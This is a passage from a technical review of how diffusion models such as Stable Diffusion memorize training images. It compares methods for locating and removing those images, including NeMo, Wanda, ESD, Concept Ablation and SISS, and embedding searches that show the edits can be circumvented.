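Both searches can miss an image that the model has memorized but happens not to generate. Kriplani and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a border in a random shade of grey to every training image and later having the model fill in the border. The shade is unrelated to the picture, so a model can get it right consistently only if it has memorized that image. The test works only on models trained with such borders, which rules out the usual releases of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

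### What makes an image likely to be memorized

Duplication in the training data is the best-known cause of memorization. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the search covered only heavily duplicated images, so it couldn't have found many with fewer. Near-duplicates are common in web data, and Webster reports that they make up almost a third of the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.

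However, most duplicated images are not memorized. Webster found that memorized images were much more likely than other heavily duplicated ones to have the same caption on each copy. This fits the formula above, since repeating the same caption with the same image teaches the model to associate that caption with exactly one picture. A distinctive caption has a similar effect because few other images have a similar one. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) cites earlier work by Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues that identified specific captions as a major cause of memorization.

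Kim and No also point to how Stable Diffusion 1 handles short prompts. Its text encoder always produces 77 vectors, and it fills the unused places by repeating the marker that ends the prompt. The vector for that marker summarizes the whole caption. All the memorized prompts reported so far have fewer than 40 tokens, so the U-Net receives more than 30 near-copies of the summary. When Kim and No blanked out the vectors for the caption's own words, the new images had an average SSCD score of 0.42 against the original outputs, a little below the 0.5 that they count as a copy. When they instead blanked out the end marker and its repeats, the score fell to 0.04, though the images also became incoherent.

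Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder doesn't repeat the end marker, reportedly makes far fewer exact copies of training images. But the developers of version 2 also removed duplicates from its training data, so either difference, or both, could explain the reduction.

The amount of training data also affects how often a model copies. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on different numbers of images and generated 500 pictures from each model. With 100 training images, 483 of the pictures were copies. With 500 training images there were 103 copies, with 1,000 there were two in one run and six in another, and with 50,000 there were none. Training on 1,000 images for three times as long raised the count to 24.

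Finding no copies in 500 generated pictures doesn't rule out rare copying. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports recovering 1,280 different training images from about a million pictures generated by 16 models, each trained on 25,000 images from the same collection.

Memorization is rare in Stable Diffusion. The 109 copies amount to about one for every 3,200 captions tried, all taken from the most-duplicated images. An attempt on 10,000 unusual images found no copies. Google's Imagen, a larger model with a smaller training set, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated images and three of 500 unusual ones. Those three appeared only once in the training data, so duplication isn't always necessary for memorization.

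### Why most studies use the same 500 prompts

To check whether an output is a copy, researchers need a model they can run, a known training set and a list of captions that trigger copying. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has all three. Webster published a list of 500 candidate prompts, which researchers have used ever since. Kim, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) drew their Stable Diffusion targets from it in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*.

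The list is less reliable than its wide use suggests. According to Kim and No, Webster labelled only 345 of the 500 prompts as producing copies of some kind, and 86 as producing exact copies of the caption's original image. Some of the other prompts work only from particular starting noises or reproduce a different training image. Kim and No kept the 86 and added 372 prompts from MemBench, a newer benchmark, after checking that each reproduced its image consistently.

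Majhi and Bagchi audited 61 MemBench images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a statistical test designed to keep the expected share of false positives at 5%. They confirmed 36 as memorized, or 46 with a version that also detects occasional copying.

Newer models provide fewer cases to study. Webster recovered 71 exact copies and 45 templates from Stable Diffusion 1, but at most four exact copies and 21 templates from version 2. Removing duplicates evidently works better against exact copies, because the pictures behind a template differ enough that the filter misses them. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) therefore tests only template cases on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and *Broken Memories* (2026) uses 219 prompts for version 2.1. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) adds Realistic Vision, a community model descended from version 1, in which Webster found a larger number of exact copies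 than in the original.

Kim and No wrote in May 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization. In *Unconsciously Forget*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report removing "memorized" content from FLUX by deleting parts of the network. But they tested characters, films and celebrities, which this report treats as concepts, and didn't check for copies of single training images. The number of training images these models can reproduce is therefore still unknown.

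### NeMo: looking for unusual neurons

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, proposed that a few neurons trigger each memorized image. A neuron here is one output of a layer. Their method, NeMo, searches the value layers of cross-attention, through which the content of the prompt enters the U-Net. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and prompt $y$, it computes

$$z_i^l(y)=\frac{a_i^l(y)-\mu_i^l}{\sigma_i^l}$$

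Here $a_i^l(y)$ is the neuron's average activation on the prompt, and $\mu_i^l$ and $\sigma_i^l$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation on ordinary prompts. A neuron that averages 0.20 on ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.50 on a memorized prompt has a score of 6.

NeMo first switches off every neuron with a score above 5 or below -5, then measures how similar the first denoising step is across different starting noises. If the similarity is still unusually high, the prompt probably still triggers a copy, so NeMo lowers the threshold and also switches off the most active neurons in each layer until the similarity falls to a normal level. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those whose return would restore the copying. This last stage reduces the typical number of neurons for a verbatim image from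 26.5 to a median of 4. The median for templates is 21.

For 28 verbatim prompts, switching off a single neuron was enough to stop the model from reproducing the training image. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median SSCD similarity score between the outputs and the verbatim images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. Switching off up to 750 neurons had little effect on the quality of everyday pictures.

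Such a neuron doesn't necessarily store an image. Two neurons in the first layer accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts, and Hintersdorf and colleagues associate one with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. They also caution that the selected neurons only trigger the copying, which other parts of the U-Net carry out.

### Wanda: looking for influential weights

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, made a different proposal, that all memorized images depend on the same small set of weights. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, and applied it to the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which process each location of the image separately. The score of a weight is its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives:

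$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert H_j\rVert_2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert H_j\rVert_2$ measures how active input $j$ is across a set of memorized prompts. A weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 2 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, while a weight of 2 with an input strength of 0.1 scores only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. For each output, the method takes the 1% of weights with the highest scores and selects those that score higher on the memorized prompts than on an empty prompt. It repeats this for several early denoising steps and sets all the selected weights to zero.

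The method found very similar sets of weights from different groups of ten memorized prompts, and deleting the weights found with one group also reduced copying for the rest of the 500 prompts. Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorization lies in one compact part of the model. However, the method compares memorized prompts with an empty prompt rather than with ordinary captions, so the overlap may partly consist of weights that any detailed prompt would use.

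### A test with other text embeddings

Both methods measure success by prompting the model with the original captions. Kowalczuk and colleagues, who include all five of NeMo's developers, tested whether the pruned models could still produce the same images from other inputs. They applied each method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then searched for text embeddings that would reproduce each image the model had memorized verbatim.

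With the original captions, the memorization rate fell from 98% to 20% after NeMo and to 0% after Wanda. With the embeddings found by the search, the rate was 99% after NeMo and 72% after Wanda. The same search also brings back nearly every image after ESD or Concept Ablation.

More aggressive pruning didn't solve the problem. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied NeMo five times, each time targeting the new triggers, and the search still recovered 99% of the images. Using Wanda to delete 10% of the weights instead of 1% lowered the recovery rate to 1%, but FID on everyday captions rose to 37.3, compared with 14.4 for the unedited model. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search recovered all the images after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

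The search requires the model's weights and a copy of the image, so it is a diagnostic tool and not a realistic way to steal pictures. When Kowalczuk and colleagues limited a search to prompts that someone could type, it didn't recover any images from the pruned models. Pruning may therefore provide useful protection for a service that accepts only typed prompts.

### Could the search be creating the copies?

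A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the latent it helps to produce. With that much freedom, a search over embeddings may be able to make the model produce any image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 steps, the unedited model reproduced all 100 of the ordinary, non-memorized photographs they tried. Finding an embedding that reproduces an image therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized it.

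The difference is in how long the search takes. Memorized images usually appeared within about ten steps on the unedited model, whereas the ordinary photographs needed around 500. Pictures that the model had generated itself from ordinary captions still needed about 200. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore stopped the search at 50 steps. The table gives the share of images reproduced after searches of different lengths:

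| Search steps | Memorized, after NeMo | Memorized, after Wanda | Not memorized, unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

The main results give slightly lower figures at 50 steps, 72% for Wanda and 0% for the images that were not memorized.

The choice of 50 steps hardly affects the conclusion, because the gap is also wide at 25 and 100 steps. The search also doesn't need to start near the original caption. From random starting points, it recovered 99% of the images after NeMo and 78% after Wanda. But it can fail on images that the model once memorized, since it recovered only 2% after a repair that Kowalczuk and colleagues propose.

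This control also gives a rough error rate for the 50-step search (the 2% in the table). Most copy counts lack one. Majhi and Bagchi point out that a fixed similarity threshold has no known error rate, and that researchers need to compare each result with control images treated in the same way. When they compared images with random ones instead, the test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls.

With the cap, therefore, the objection that the search creates these copies from nothing no longer holds, at least for verbatim images. The evidence is less clear for template images. When Kowalczuk and colleagues compared only the foregrounds, the search recovered 35% of them after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% of non-memorized images.

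The cap doesn't explain why the verbatim images are easier to reach. One reason may be that portraits, posters and product shots are simpler to reproduce than the everyday scenes used to measure search times. Testing a model trained without these images would settle this, but the study doesn't include one. The speed of the search shows that the pruned models remain far closer to producing these images than to producing ordinary ones. This is good evidence that pruning left much of the memorization in place, but it doesn't show where in the model the memorization is.

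### Evidence against a few responsible weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for text embeddings that trigger a single memorized image, starting from 100 random points in the embedding space. All 100 searches found a trigger, usually close to the starting point, and the triggers were even further apart than the starting points. Searches that began at the embeddings of 100 unrelated prompts gave the same result. Blocking the region around the original caption therefore leaves many other embeddings that can still produce the image.

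They then compared the model's activations for these triggers, using the same starting noise each time. Although the triggers all produce one picture, their activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce 100 different memorized images. This isn't very surprising in NeMo's layers, because value layers compute their activations directly from the text embedding, and the embeddings were far apart. The similar result in the feed-forward layers, where the differences were only slightly smaller, is stronger evidence. Both comparisons cover only the first denoising step, though, and the activations may become more alike as the picture takes shape.

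NeMo and Wanda use activations to choose what to delete, so different triggers also lead them to different weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of weights two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two selections of 100 weights have 75 in common, the overlap is 75/125, or 0.6. Wanda's selections for different triggers of the same image had an overlap below 0.6 in most layers.

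NeMo's agreement was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6. But NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and two empty selections count as perfect agreement. For both methods, selections from different triggers of one image agreed about as well as selections from prompts for different images, so neither method seems to identify weights specific to a particular image.

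The two methods also locate the responsible components at different depths. NeMo finds most of the responsible neurons in the first layer it searches, while Wanda finds responsible weights in every layer. This difference is weaker evidence than the rest because NeMo searches value layers and Wanda searches feed-forward layers, so they could never have selected the same weights.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization is spread through the model. Their results are clear evidence that deleting the weights chosen by NeMo or Wanda doesn't delete the image. The image could still be stored in a small set of weights elsewhere, such as in the self-attention or convolutional layers, which neither method searches. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already tried switching off neurons in the convolutional layers, but the copying continued.

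## Why a memorized image is hard to treat as a concept

Deleting the weights that NeMo or Wanda selects stops a model from copying a memorized image when someone types the original caption, but other inputs can still trigger the copy. A developer might instead try concept-removal methods such as ESD and Concept Ablation. These accept any text as a target, so the developer could enter the image's caption in place of "Van Gogh" or "Grumpy Cat".

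This works fairly well if users only type that caption. In a test on 112 memorized images, a model edited with ESD still copied 11% of them when given their captions, and 98% when given text embeddings found by a search. Erased concepts also tend to come back under such searches, so part of the problem is that ESD only suppresses its targets. But concept removal also relies on several things that a single photograph doesn't have.

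### What a concept has that a photograph lacks

Grumpy Cat is an easy concept to remove. The name refers to one cat and hardly anything else, and any other cat makes a sensible replacement. The model can also draw that cat in many settings, so training can separate it from its surroundings.

The memorized photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, is much harder to specify. According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, its caption in the training data is "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", and her name alone is enough to make the model reproduce it. But her name applies to every picture of her, so if a developer removes "Ann Graham Lotz" as a concept and the method works as intended, the model will stop drawing her altogether. Lotz might welcome that, but it goes much further than a photographer's request to remove one image.

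No other ordinary phrase picks out only this photograph either. "Portrait" covers a huge number of unrelated pictures. The full caption is more specific, but it doesn't describe her face, clothes or background, and a website could use the same words for a different picture of her. Some captions have even less to do with what the image shows. Kumari and colleagues used a headline, "Sony Boss Confirms Bloodborne Expansion is Coming" (*Bloodborne* is a video game), and a file name, "VAN GOGH CAFE TERASSE copy.jpg". The model connects these words with these pictures only because they appeared together in the training data.

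A text embedding could identify a memorized image more exactly, but a single image can have at least 100 embeddings that trigger it, so blocking one would still leave the others working.

A memorized photograph also offers little variety to learn from. The model's pictures of Grumpy Cat share a scowl but differ in details such as the sofa, whereas a strongly memorized image comes out the same every time. Prompted with the headline "*The Long Dark* Gets First Trailer, Steam Early Access", about another video game, the unedited model copied the same picture in every sample that Kumari and colleagues generated. ESD and Concept Ablation normally train on the model's own pictures, so generating more of them doesn't add variety.

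Kim and colleagues give a short version of this argument in a September 2026 paper on data-point unlearning. They write that concept methods define what to delete by its meaning, and so can't precisely remove one training example while keeping related content. They state this as background and don't test it.

### What ESD pushes away from when there is only one picture

ESD's formulas suggest why the lack of variety matters. The explanation below is derived from those formulas, not from experiments. It assumes that a caption $c$ always produces the same photograph and that the original model predicts noise as accurately as its training data allow.

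With the caption, the photograph's own latent $z_{\text{photo}}$ is the only clean latent that could lie behind the noisy latent $z_t$, so the best possible noise prediction is

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_{\text{photo}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

With an empty prompt, the formula is the same except that $\bar z$, the average over all the pictures that could lie behind $z_t$, takes the place of $z_{\text{photo}}$. Putting both predictions into ESD's training target gives

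$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\big[\bar z+\eta\,(\bar z-z_{\text{photo}})\big]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A model that makes this prediction treats the expression in square brackets as the clean latent. With $\eta=1$, that point is as far from the average picture as the photograph is, but on the opposite side. ESD therefore pushes the model away from everything that distinguishes the photograph from the average picture, including the pose, the lighting and the wall in the background.

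For a concept with varied examples, most of these details cancel out. Take two numbers from the latent, one from a location on a person's face and one from the background. Suppose both are 0.1 in the average picture. A well-known person has many photographs, in which the first number is always about 0.9 and the second might be -0.6, 0.1 or 0.8, which averages 0.1. At the noisiest steps, where the model can't yet tell which of these pictures it is drawing, the targets with $\eta=1$ are:

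| | Face | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Average picture, empty prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average of many photographs of one person | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ESD's target for that person | -0.7 | 0.1 |
| A single memorized photograph | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ESD's target for that photograph | -0.7 | -0.6 |

ESD changes the well-known person's face and leaves the background unchanged. It changes both in the memorized photograph, because nothing in the training signal separates the person from the setting or from this particular picture of her.

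The same formula suggests that ESD is also weak at the later steps, when $z_t$ already shows most of the picture and the model predicts the photograph even from an empty prompt. Then $\bar z$ is close to $z_{\text{photo}}$, so the target is nearly the same as the original prediction. ESD thus trains the model not to start the photograph when given the caption, but does little to train it not to finish a photograph already begun. This applies to concepts too, and it fits the finding that models edited with ESD often complete an object or a style that the original model has begun.

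The derivation describes an ideal case, which the headline about *The Long Dark* fits better than Lotz's name does, because her name produces her photograph in only about a quarter of samples. The derivation also covers only the prediction for the caption. How far the change spreads to other prompts depends on what they share with the caption, which in Lotz's case would be her name.

### Finding something else to draw

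Concept Ablation should cause fewer unwanted changes, because the developer picks a replacement that can keep the photograph's subject. The method can train the model towards a different picture of Lotz instead of pushing it away from the memorized one. But it needs an anchor prompt that describes similar content without triggering the copy, and such prompts are hard to find.

Kumari and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for five prompts that described similar content to each memorized image. In many cases, these prompts produced the memorized image too. Kumari and colleagues then dealt with the copies in several steps:

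1. They had ChatGPT write more paraphrases and measured how often each one led to a copy.
2. They added the three worst offenders to the original caption, giving four target prompts for each image.
3. They used the ten prompts that copied least as anchors, and checked by eye that the paraphrases still suited the image.
4. They generated 1,000 images from the anchors, discarded any that an image-similarity measure identified as copies, and trained on the rest.

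To remove a memorized image, the researchers had to know what it looks like and test every paraphrase of its prompt against it, whereas removing Grumpy Cat only required swapping one phrase for another.

Paraphrasing is difficult when the trigger is a name, because a paraphrase that keeps the name may keep the trigger, and one that drops it describes a different subject. All five anchors that Kumari and colleagues list for Lotz contain her full name, in phrases such as "Picture of" and "Portrait of". Those anchors preserve the model's ability to depict her, which is what a photographer objecting only to the copying of one photograph would want. They are possible because the model doesn't always copy the photograph and can generate other pictures of her.

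For other images, the anchors were further from the caption. The anchors for the headline about Sony and *Bloodborne* were scenes from the game, such as a hunter fleeing a beast down an alley. After the edit, someone who types the headline should get artwork inspired by the game. The researchers' choice seems reasonable, but nothing in the headline determines it. The easiest case was probably "Portrait of Tiger in black and white by Lukas Holas", because the caption describes the picture and other black-and-white tigers are obvious alternatives.

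Kumari and colleagues accepted an anchor if it led to a copy less than 30% of the time. This limit is loose, because Concept Ablation trains the model to produce the same distribution of images for the caption as for the anchor. Even if that training worked perfectly, an anchor that led to a copy 30% of the time would leave the caption doing the same. They found that Lotz's name produced a copy in 26.5% of samples before any edit, so the name would have passed the test as an anchor for itself.

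Discarding copies from the training images only partly solves this. In the version of Concept Ablation that Kumari and colleagues used, the training target is the network's own noise prediction for the anchor prompt. If the anchor sometimes triggers the photograph, that prediction is still biased towards the photograph at the noisiest steps, even when the training images are clean. The low copy rates after training suggest that the chosen anchors produced copies much less often than the limit allowed, though Kumari and colleagues don't report the anchors' rates.

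When Kowalczuk and colleagues applied Concept Ablation to a much larger set of 112 images, they couldn't find anchors for all of them. For seven heavily memorized captions, ChatGPT produced no valid paraphrase that avoided reproducing the memorized image, so those seven images, about 6% of the set, stayed in the model. They probably include some that a developer would most want to remove.

### Famous works behave more like concepts

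A few single images do have most of what concept removal needs. People refer to *The Starry Night* by its title, the web has many photographs of it with different crops, colours and frames, and another painting of a night sky is a natural replacement.

Gandikota and colleagues removed this painting with a variant of ESD. They added noise to the original picture and trained on the result, instead of on latents generated by the edited model. The developer can therefore specify the target with a file as well as a title, and training continues to use the right picture even after the model has stopped generating it. The loss still changes the prediction only for a particular prompt.

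In their sample pictures, prompting with the title no longer produces a recognizable version of *The Starry Night*, while Van Gogh's general style and other memorized artworks look much the same. They don't report a copy-detection score, so it is unclear how often the model would copy the painting over many attempts.

When Gandikota and colleagues removed several artworks at once, other memorized artworks also changed noticeably, as measured by LPIPS between images generated before and after the edit. Images of things other than artworks barely changed. The derivation above suggests a possible reason. If ESD pushes the model away from everything in each painting, repeated edits will also push it away from features that famous paintings share. The prompts for artworks may also resemble one another, which would have the same effect.

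Kumari and colleagues' results also suggest that *The Starry Night* behaves as a concept in its own right. The painting survived when they removed Van Gogh's style, but disappeared once they also targeted "starry night painting".

Fame makes a painting harder to remove in one respect. People can refer to a well-known painting by its title in several languages, by its artist or by a description, so a developer has to block many wordings, as with any other concept. We therefore can't infer much from the ESD result for *The Starry Night* about how well the method would work on a stranger's photograph, which has no title and may exist on the web in only one form.

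### Tests with the original captions

Kumari and colleagues tested Concept Ablation on eight memorized images, editing the model for each. They counted an output as a copy if its SSCD score against the memorized image was at least 0.5. The table gives the percentage of samples that were copies:

| Prompt | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Headline about *The Long Dark* | 100.0 | 0.0 |
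| Headline about a *Captain Marvel* poster | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| Headline about *Bloodborne* | 83.5 | 0.5 |
| Product name of a phone case with a New Orleans house | 65.5 | 0.0 |
| File name of a Van Gogh café scene | 56.5 | 1.5 |
| Caption of the tiger portrait | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Ann Graham Lotz's name | 26.5 | 0.0 |
| Product name of a canvas print with the letter M | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the eight | 60.1 | 0.3 |

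This is close to complete removal, at least for these prompts, but it took more training than removing a concept does. Kumari and colleagues trained all the weights, using 800 steps for seven of the eight images, compared with 200 when they removed a style or a character in the same way. They also doubled the learning rate. The eighth image, Lotz's photograph, needed only the usual settings, perhaps because the model had copied it less consistently.

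The test on memorized images is narrower than the tests on concepts. The paper evaluates the removal of Grumpy Cat on separately written prompts, but it reports copy rates for memorized images only on prompts that were themselves training targets. Its sample pictures show that the edited model draws varied images from these prompts, but the copy rates don't measure whether it still draws the same subjects well when the prompt is worded differently.

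Lyu and colleagues also say that their rank-1 adapter, SPM, can erase memorized images as well as objects, styles and sexual content. Captions pose an extra difficulty for SPM because its strength depends on the larger of two values, the prompt's similarity to the target and the share of the target's tokens that appear in the prompt. Counting shared tokens makes sense for a short, distinctive name such as "Van Gogh" but much less sense for a caption full of common words.

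Suppose a developer trains an SPM on "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", and each of its eight words is one token. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" contains three of the eight, which gives 0.375. The prompt "a living room with the light on in winter" contains five, which gives 0.625, so the adapter would run more strongly for the living room than for the name that triggers the photograph. The software uses the larger of this figure and the similarity between embeddings, so the similarity may raise the figure for the name but can't lower it for the living room. If the developer instead uses only her name as the target, the adapter runs at full strength for every request for a picture of her.

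### Tests with other triggers

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk and colleagues applied ESD and Concept Ablation to the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized verbatim. They measured the memorization rate first with the original captions, then with the text embeddings found by their 50-step search.

| Model | Images copied from captions | Images copied from searched embeddings | FID on everyday captions |
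|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98% | – | 14.44 |
| After ESD | 11% | 98% | 13.45 |
| After Concept Ablation | 29% | 97% | 16.03 |

With the right embedding, the edited models reproduced the training images about as accurately as the unedited model did. The recovered images had a typical SSCD score against the originals of 0.90 after ESD and 0.91 after Concept Ablation. Even Wanda did better on this test, with 72% of the images recovered.

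Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that ESD and Concept Ablation fail because each treats one prompt, or a few variations on it, as the only trigger. Their finding that triggers are spread throughout the embedding space supports this explanation.

ESD did better than Concept Ablation on the original captions, probably in part because it doesn't need an anchor. It also took one hour and seven minutes, compared with 17 hours and 45 minutes for Concept Ablation. Most of the extra time went into generating 1,000 images from paraphrases for each caption, which took about eight minutes per caption.

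Images still fit their captions after ESD, with a CLIP similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.33 for the unedited model. The edited model seems to have drawn a different picture that suited the caption equally well. This result doesn't match the derivation for ESD, which predicts a strong push away from everything in each photograph, so that the new images no longer fit their captions. It is only a partial check, because CLIP similarity is a crude measure and each caption received little training.

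The damage could still appear elsewhere, for example in other pictures of the same people. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked for this after Wanda and after their own repair method by generating images from ten paraphrases of each caption. They don't report the same check for ESD or Concept Ablation, so the effect of those methods on related pictures is unclear.

### Why the results differ so much

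Concept Ablation left copies in 0.3% of samples in one study and copied 29% of the images in the other, even though both used captions as prompts. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Kumari and colleagues | Kowalczuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized images | 8 | 112 |
| SSCD score that counts as a copy | 0.5 or more | above 0.7 |
| What the rate counts | share of samples that are copies | share of images copied at least once in ten attempts |
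| Triggers | captions | captions, then searched embeddings |

The different thresholds can't explain the gap. Kumari and colleagues used 0.5, which counts more outputs as copies than 0.7 does, so their 0.3% would stay the same or fall at the higher threshold.

Counting the best of ten attempts does make removal look worse, but not by enough. If a model copies an image in a share $p$ of samples, the chance of at least one copy in ten attempts is

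$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

For the image that remained in 1.5% of samples, this comes to 14%. For the two at 0.5%, it is about 5% each, and for the other five it is zero. Averaged over all eight images, Kumari and colleagues' result would therefore be about 3% by the other study's way of counting, still far below 29%.

The seven images without usable anchors account for some of the remaining failures. A rate of 29% is about 32 of the 112 images. Excluding the seven leaves about 25 of 105, or 24%, so most of the failures happened even though an anchor was available.

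Another likely cause is too little training per image. Kowalczuk and colleagues say they trained ESD for 10,000 steps, 10 times as many as in the original paper, and Concept Ablation for 12,000, 15 times as many. But the running times suggest that each method was trained in a single run covering all the images. If so, despite the longer runs, ESD had only about 90 steps per image and Concept Ablation about 110, compared with the 800 that Kumari and colleagues used for most of their images.

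More training steps might not have closed the gap, because Kowalczuk and colleagues trained until the results stopped improving. Changing the response to 112 captions in one set of weights may be harder than changing the response to one. The images also differ. The set of eight included two that the unedited model copied in 26.5% and 4.0% of samples, whereas the model reproduces the images in the larger set very consistently. Running Concept Ablation separately on each of the 112 images would show how much the joint training matters.

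None of this changes the figures for searched embeddings. Kumari and colleagues didn't run such a search, and they warned in 2023 that a distant prompt might still bring a target back after their edit. Searching recovered 97% of the images in the later study, so there is little reason to expect that their eight images would have resisted it. Together, the results show that an edit can protect one caption very well, but that the protection hardly extends to embeddings the edit wasn't trained on.

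The trouble with anchors is better evidence than the high recovery rates that a memorized image is harder to remove than a concept. An anchor for a memorized image has to be checked in case it also produces that image, which isn't necessary when "cat" is the anchor for Grumpy Cat. The recovery rates are weaker evidence because a search for text embeddings also brought back objects and styles in about two thirds of images after ESD-x. The two searches and counting rules differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that much of the 98% comes from how little ESD changes in any model.

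### Why a larger LoRA adapter also failed

Kowalczuk and colleagues also report that LoRA failed in a different experiment. Their repair method trains all the model's weights against many triggers for each image, rather than a single caption. To save computation, they tried the same training with rank-128 LoRA adapters, once on all the fully connected layers and once on those plus the convolutional layers. After 50 epochs, ten times as many as the full method used, the search could still find embeddings that reproduced memorized images.

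They give no figures for this experiment and write only that neither version "fully" solved the problem, which could mean that a few images survived or that nearly all of them did. Even with the full version of their method, the search still recovered 2% of the images. Their description of the test also omits the learning rate and the strength of the adapter. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning, so if they kept the same one, the adapters may have learned too slowly.

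The rank is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For the cross-attention matrix with 320 rows and 768 columns, a rank-128 adapter has $128\times(320+768)=139{,}264$ trainable numbers, 57% as many as the matrix itself. That is 32 times as many as a rank-4 adapter has and 128 times as many as an SPM has. The rank-128 adapter can still shift the layer's output in only 128 of 320 possible directions, so if the repair needs small changes in many more directions, LoRA could not fully make it. Testing several ranks would settle whether rank is the limit.

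Kowalczuk and colleagues take the failure as further evidence that removing memorized images requires changes throughout the model. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because adapters on every fully connected and convolutional layer already change almost all of the network. If the failure holds up, it would be better evidence of how much each layer has to change than of how many layers have to change. The experiment also didn't test SPM or MACE, which use LoRA with quite different training losses.

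## Removing individual images directly

ESD and Concept Ablation do poorly on memorized images partly because captions often contain little information about their photographs. If a developer has the photograph, data-point unlearning methods can target it directly. The simplest of these methods require only the ordinary training loss.

### Two simple methods

Naive deletion continues to train the model on everything except the unwanted image, in the hope that the model will forget it. Alberti and colleagues tried this on a model that takes no prompts and had been trained on 30,000 celebrity faces. For each of six faces, they added noise to the photograph up to step 250 of 1,000, had the model remove the noise and compared the result with the original. The SSCD score averaged 0.87 before naive deletion and was still 0.87 after 60 steps.

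Longer training reduces copying, but not reliably. In one experiment, Kowalczuk and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 only on ordinary images it had not memorized. After five epochs (passes over the list of memorized images), the model still copied 86% of the images it had memorized verbatim when given their captions. Over the next 45 epochs, the rate swung between 6% and 55%. Throughout training, a search for other text embeddings recovered at least 91% of the images.

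Gradient ascent, also known as NegGrad, removes a single image within a few steps. But the training loss it raises has no upper limit, so the network can keep raising it by predicting ever larger amounts of noise, which damages every other image too. On the celebrity faces, 60 steps cut the similarity score to 0.02 but raised FID from 30.3 to 334.3, because the model lost the ability to generate nearly everything else along with the face.

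### How SISS combines the two

SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores), which Alberti and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, balances these two methods in a single loss. Let $X$ be the $n$ training images, $A$ the $k$ unwanted ones and $L_S$ the average diffusion loss over a set $S$. Naive deletion minimizes $L_{X\setminus A}$, the loss on the images to keep. That average is equal to

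$$L_{X\setminus A}=\frac{n}{n-k}\,L_X-\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A$$

Suppose three images to keep have losses of 1, 2 and 3, and the unwanted image has a loss of 6. The average loss over all four is $L_X=3$, and the loss on the unwanted image is $L_A=6$. The formula gives $\tfrac43\times3-\tfrac13\times6=2$, which is the average loss of the three images to keep. The formula has a keeping term, which trains the model on the whole collection, and a removal term, which applies gradient ascent to the loss on the unwanted image.

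Computing both terms directly takes two noisy pictures and two runs of the network. SISS gets both from one noisy picture $m$:

1. The program picks a training image $x$ and an unwanted image $a$ at random.
2. It adds noise to one of them to make $m$, choosing $a$ with probability $\lambda$ and $x$ otherwise.
3. It calculates how likely $m$ is as a noisy version of each image. These densities are $q(m\mid x)$ and $q(m\mid a)$.
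4. The network predicts the noise in $m$ once. The program compares this prediction with $\epsilon_x$, the noise that would turn $x$ into $m$, and with $\epsilon_a$, the noise that would turn $a$ into $m$.
5. It weights the two errors to correct for how it chose $m$.

The weights come from the mixture distribution, which describes where $m$ could have come from:

$$q_\lambda(m)=(1-\lambda)\,q(m\mid x)+\lambda\,q(m\mid a),\qquad w_x=\frac{q(m\mid x)}{q_\lambda(m)},\qquad w_a=\frac{q(m\mid a)}{q_\lambda(m)}$$

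The full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{n}{n-k}\,w_x\lVert\epsilon_x-\epsilon_\theta(m,t)\rVert_2^2-(1+s)\,\tfrac{k}{n-k}\,w_a\lVert\epsilon_a-\epsilon_\theta(m,t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

If $m$ is three times as likely to come from $x$ as from $a$ and $\lambda=0.5$, then $w_x=1.5$ and $w_a=0.5$. Neither weight can exceed 2 at this setting, which keeps training stable.

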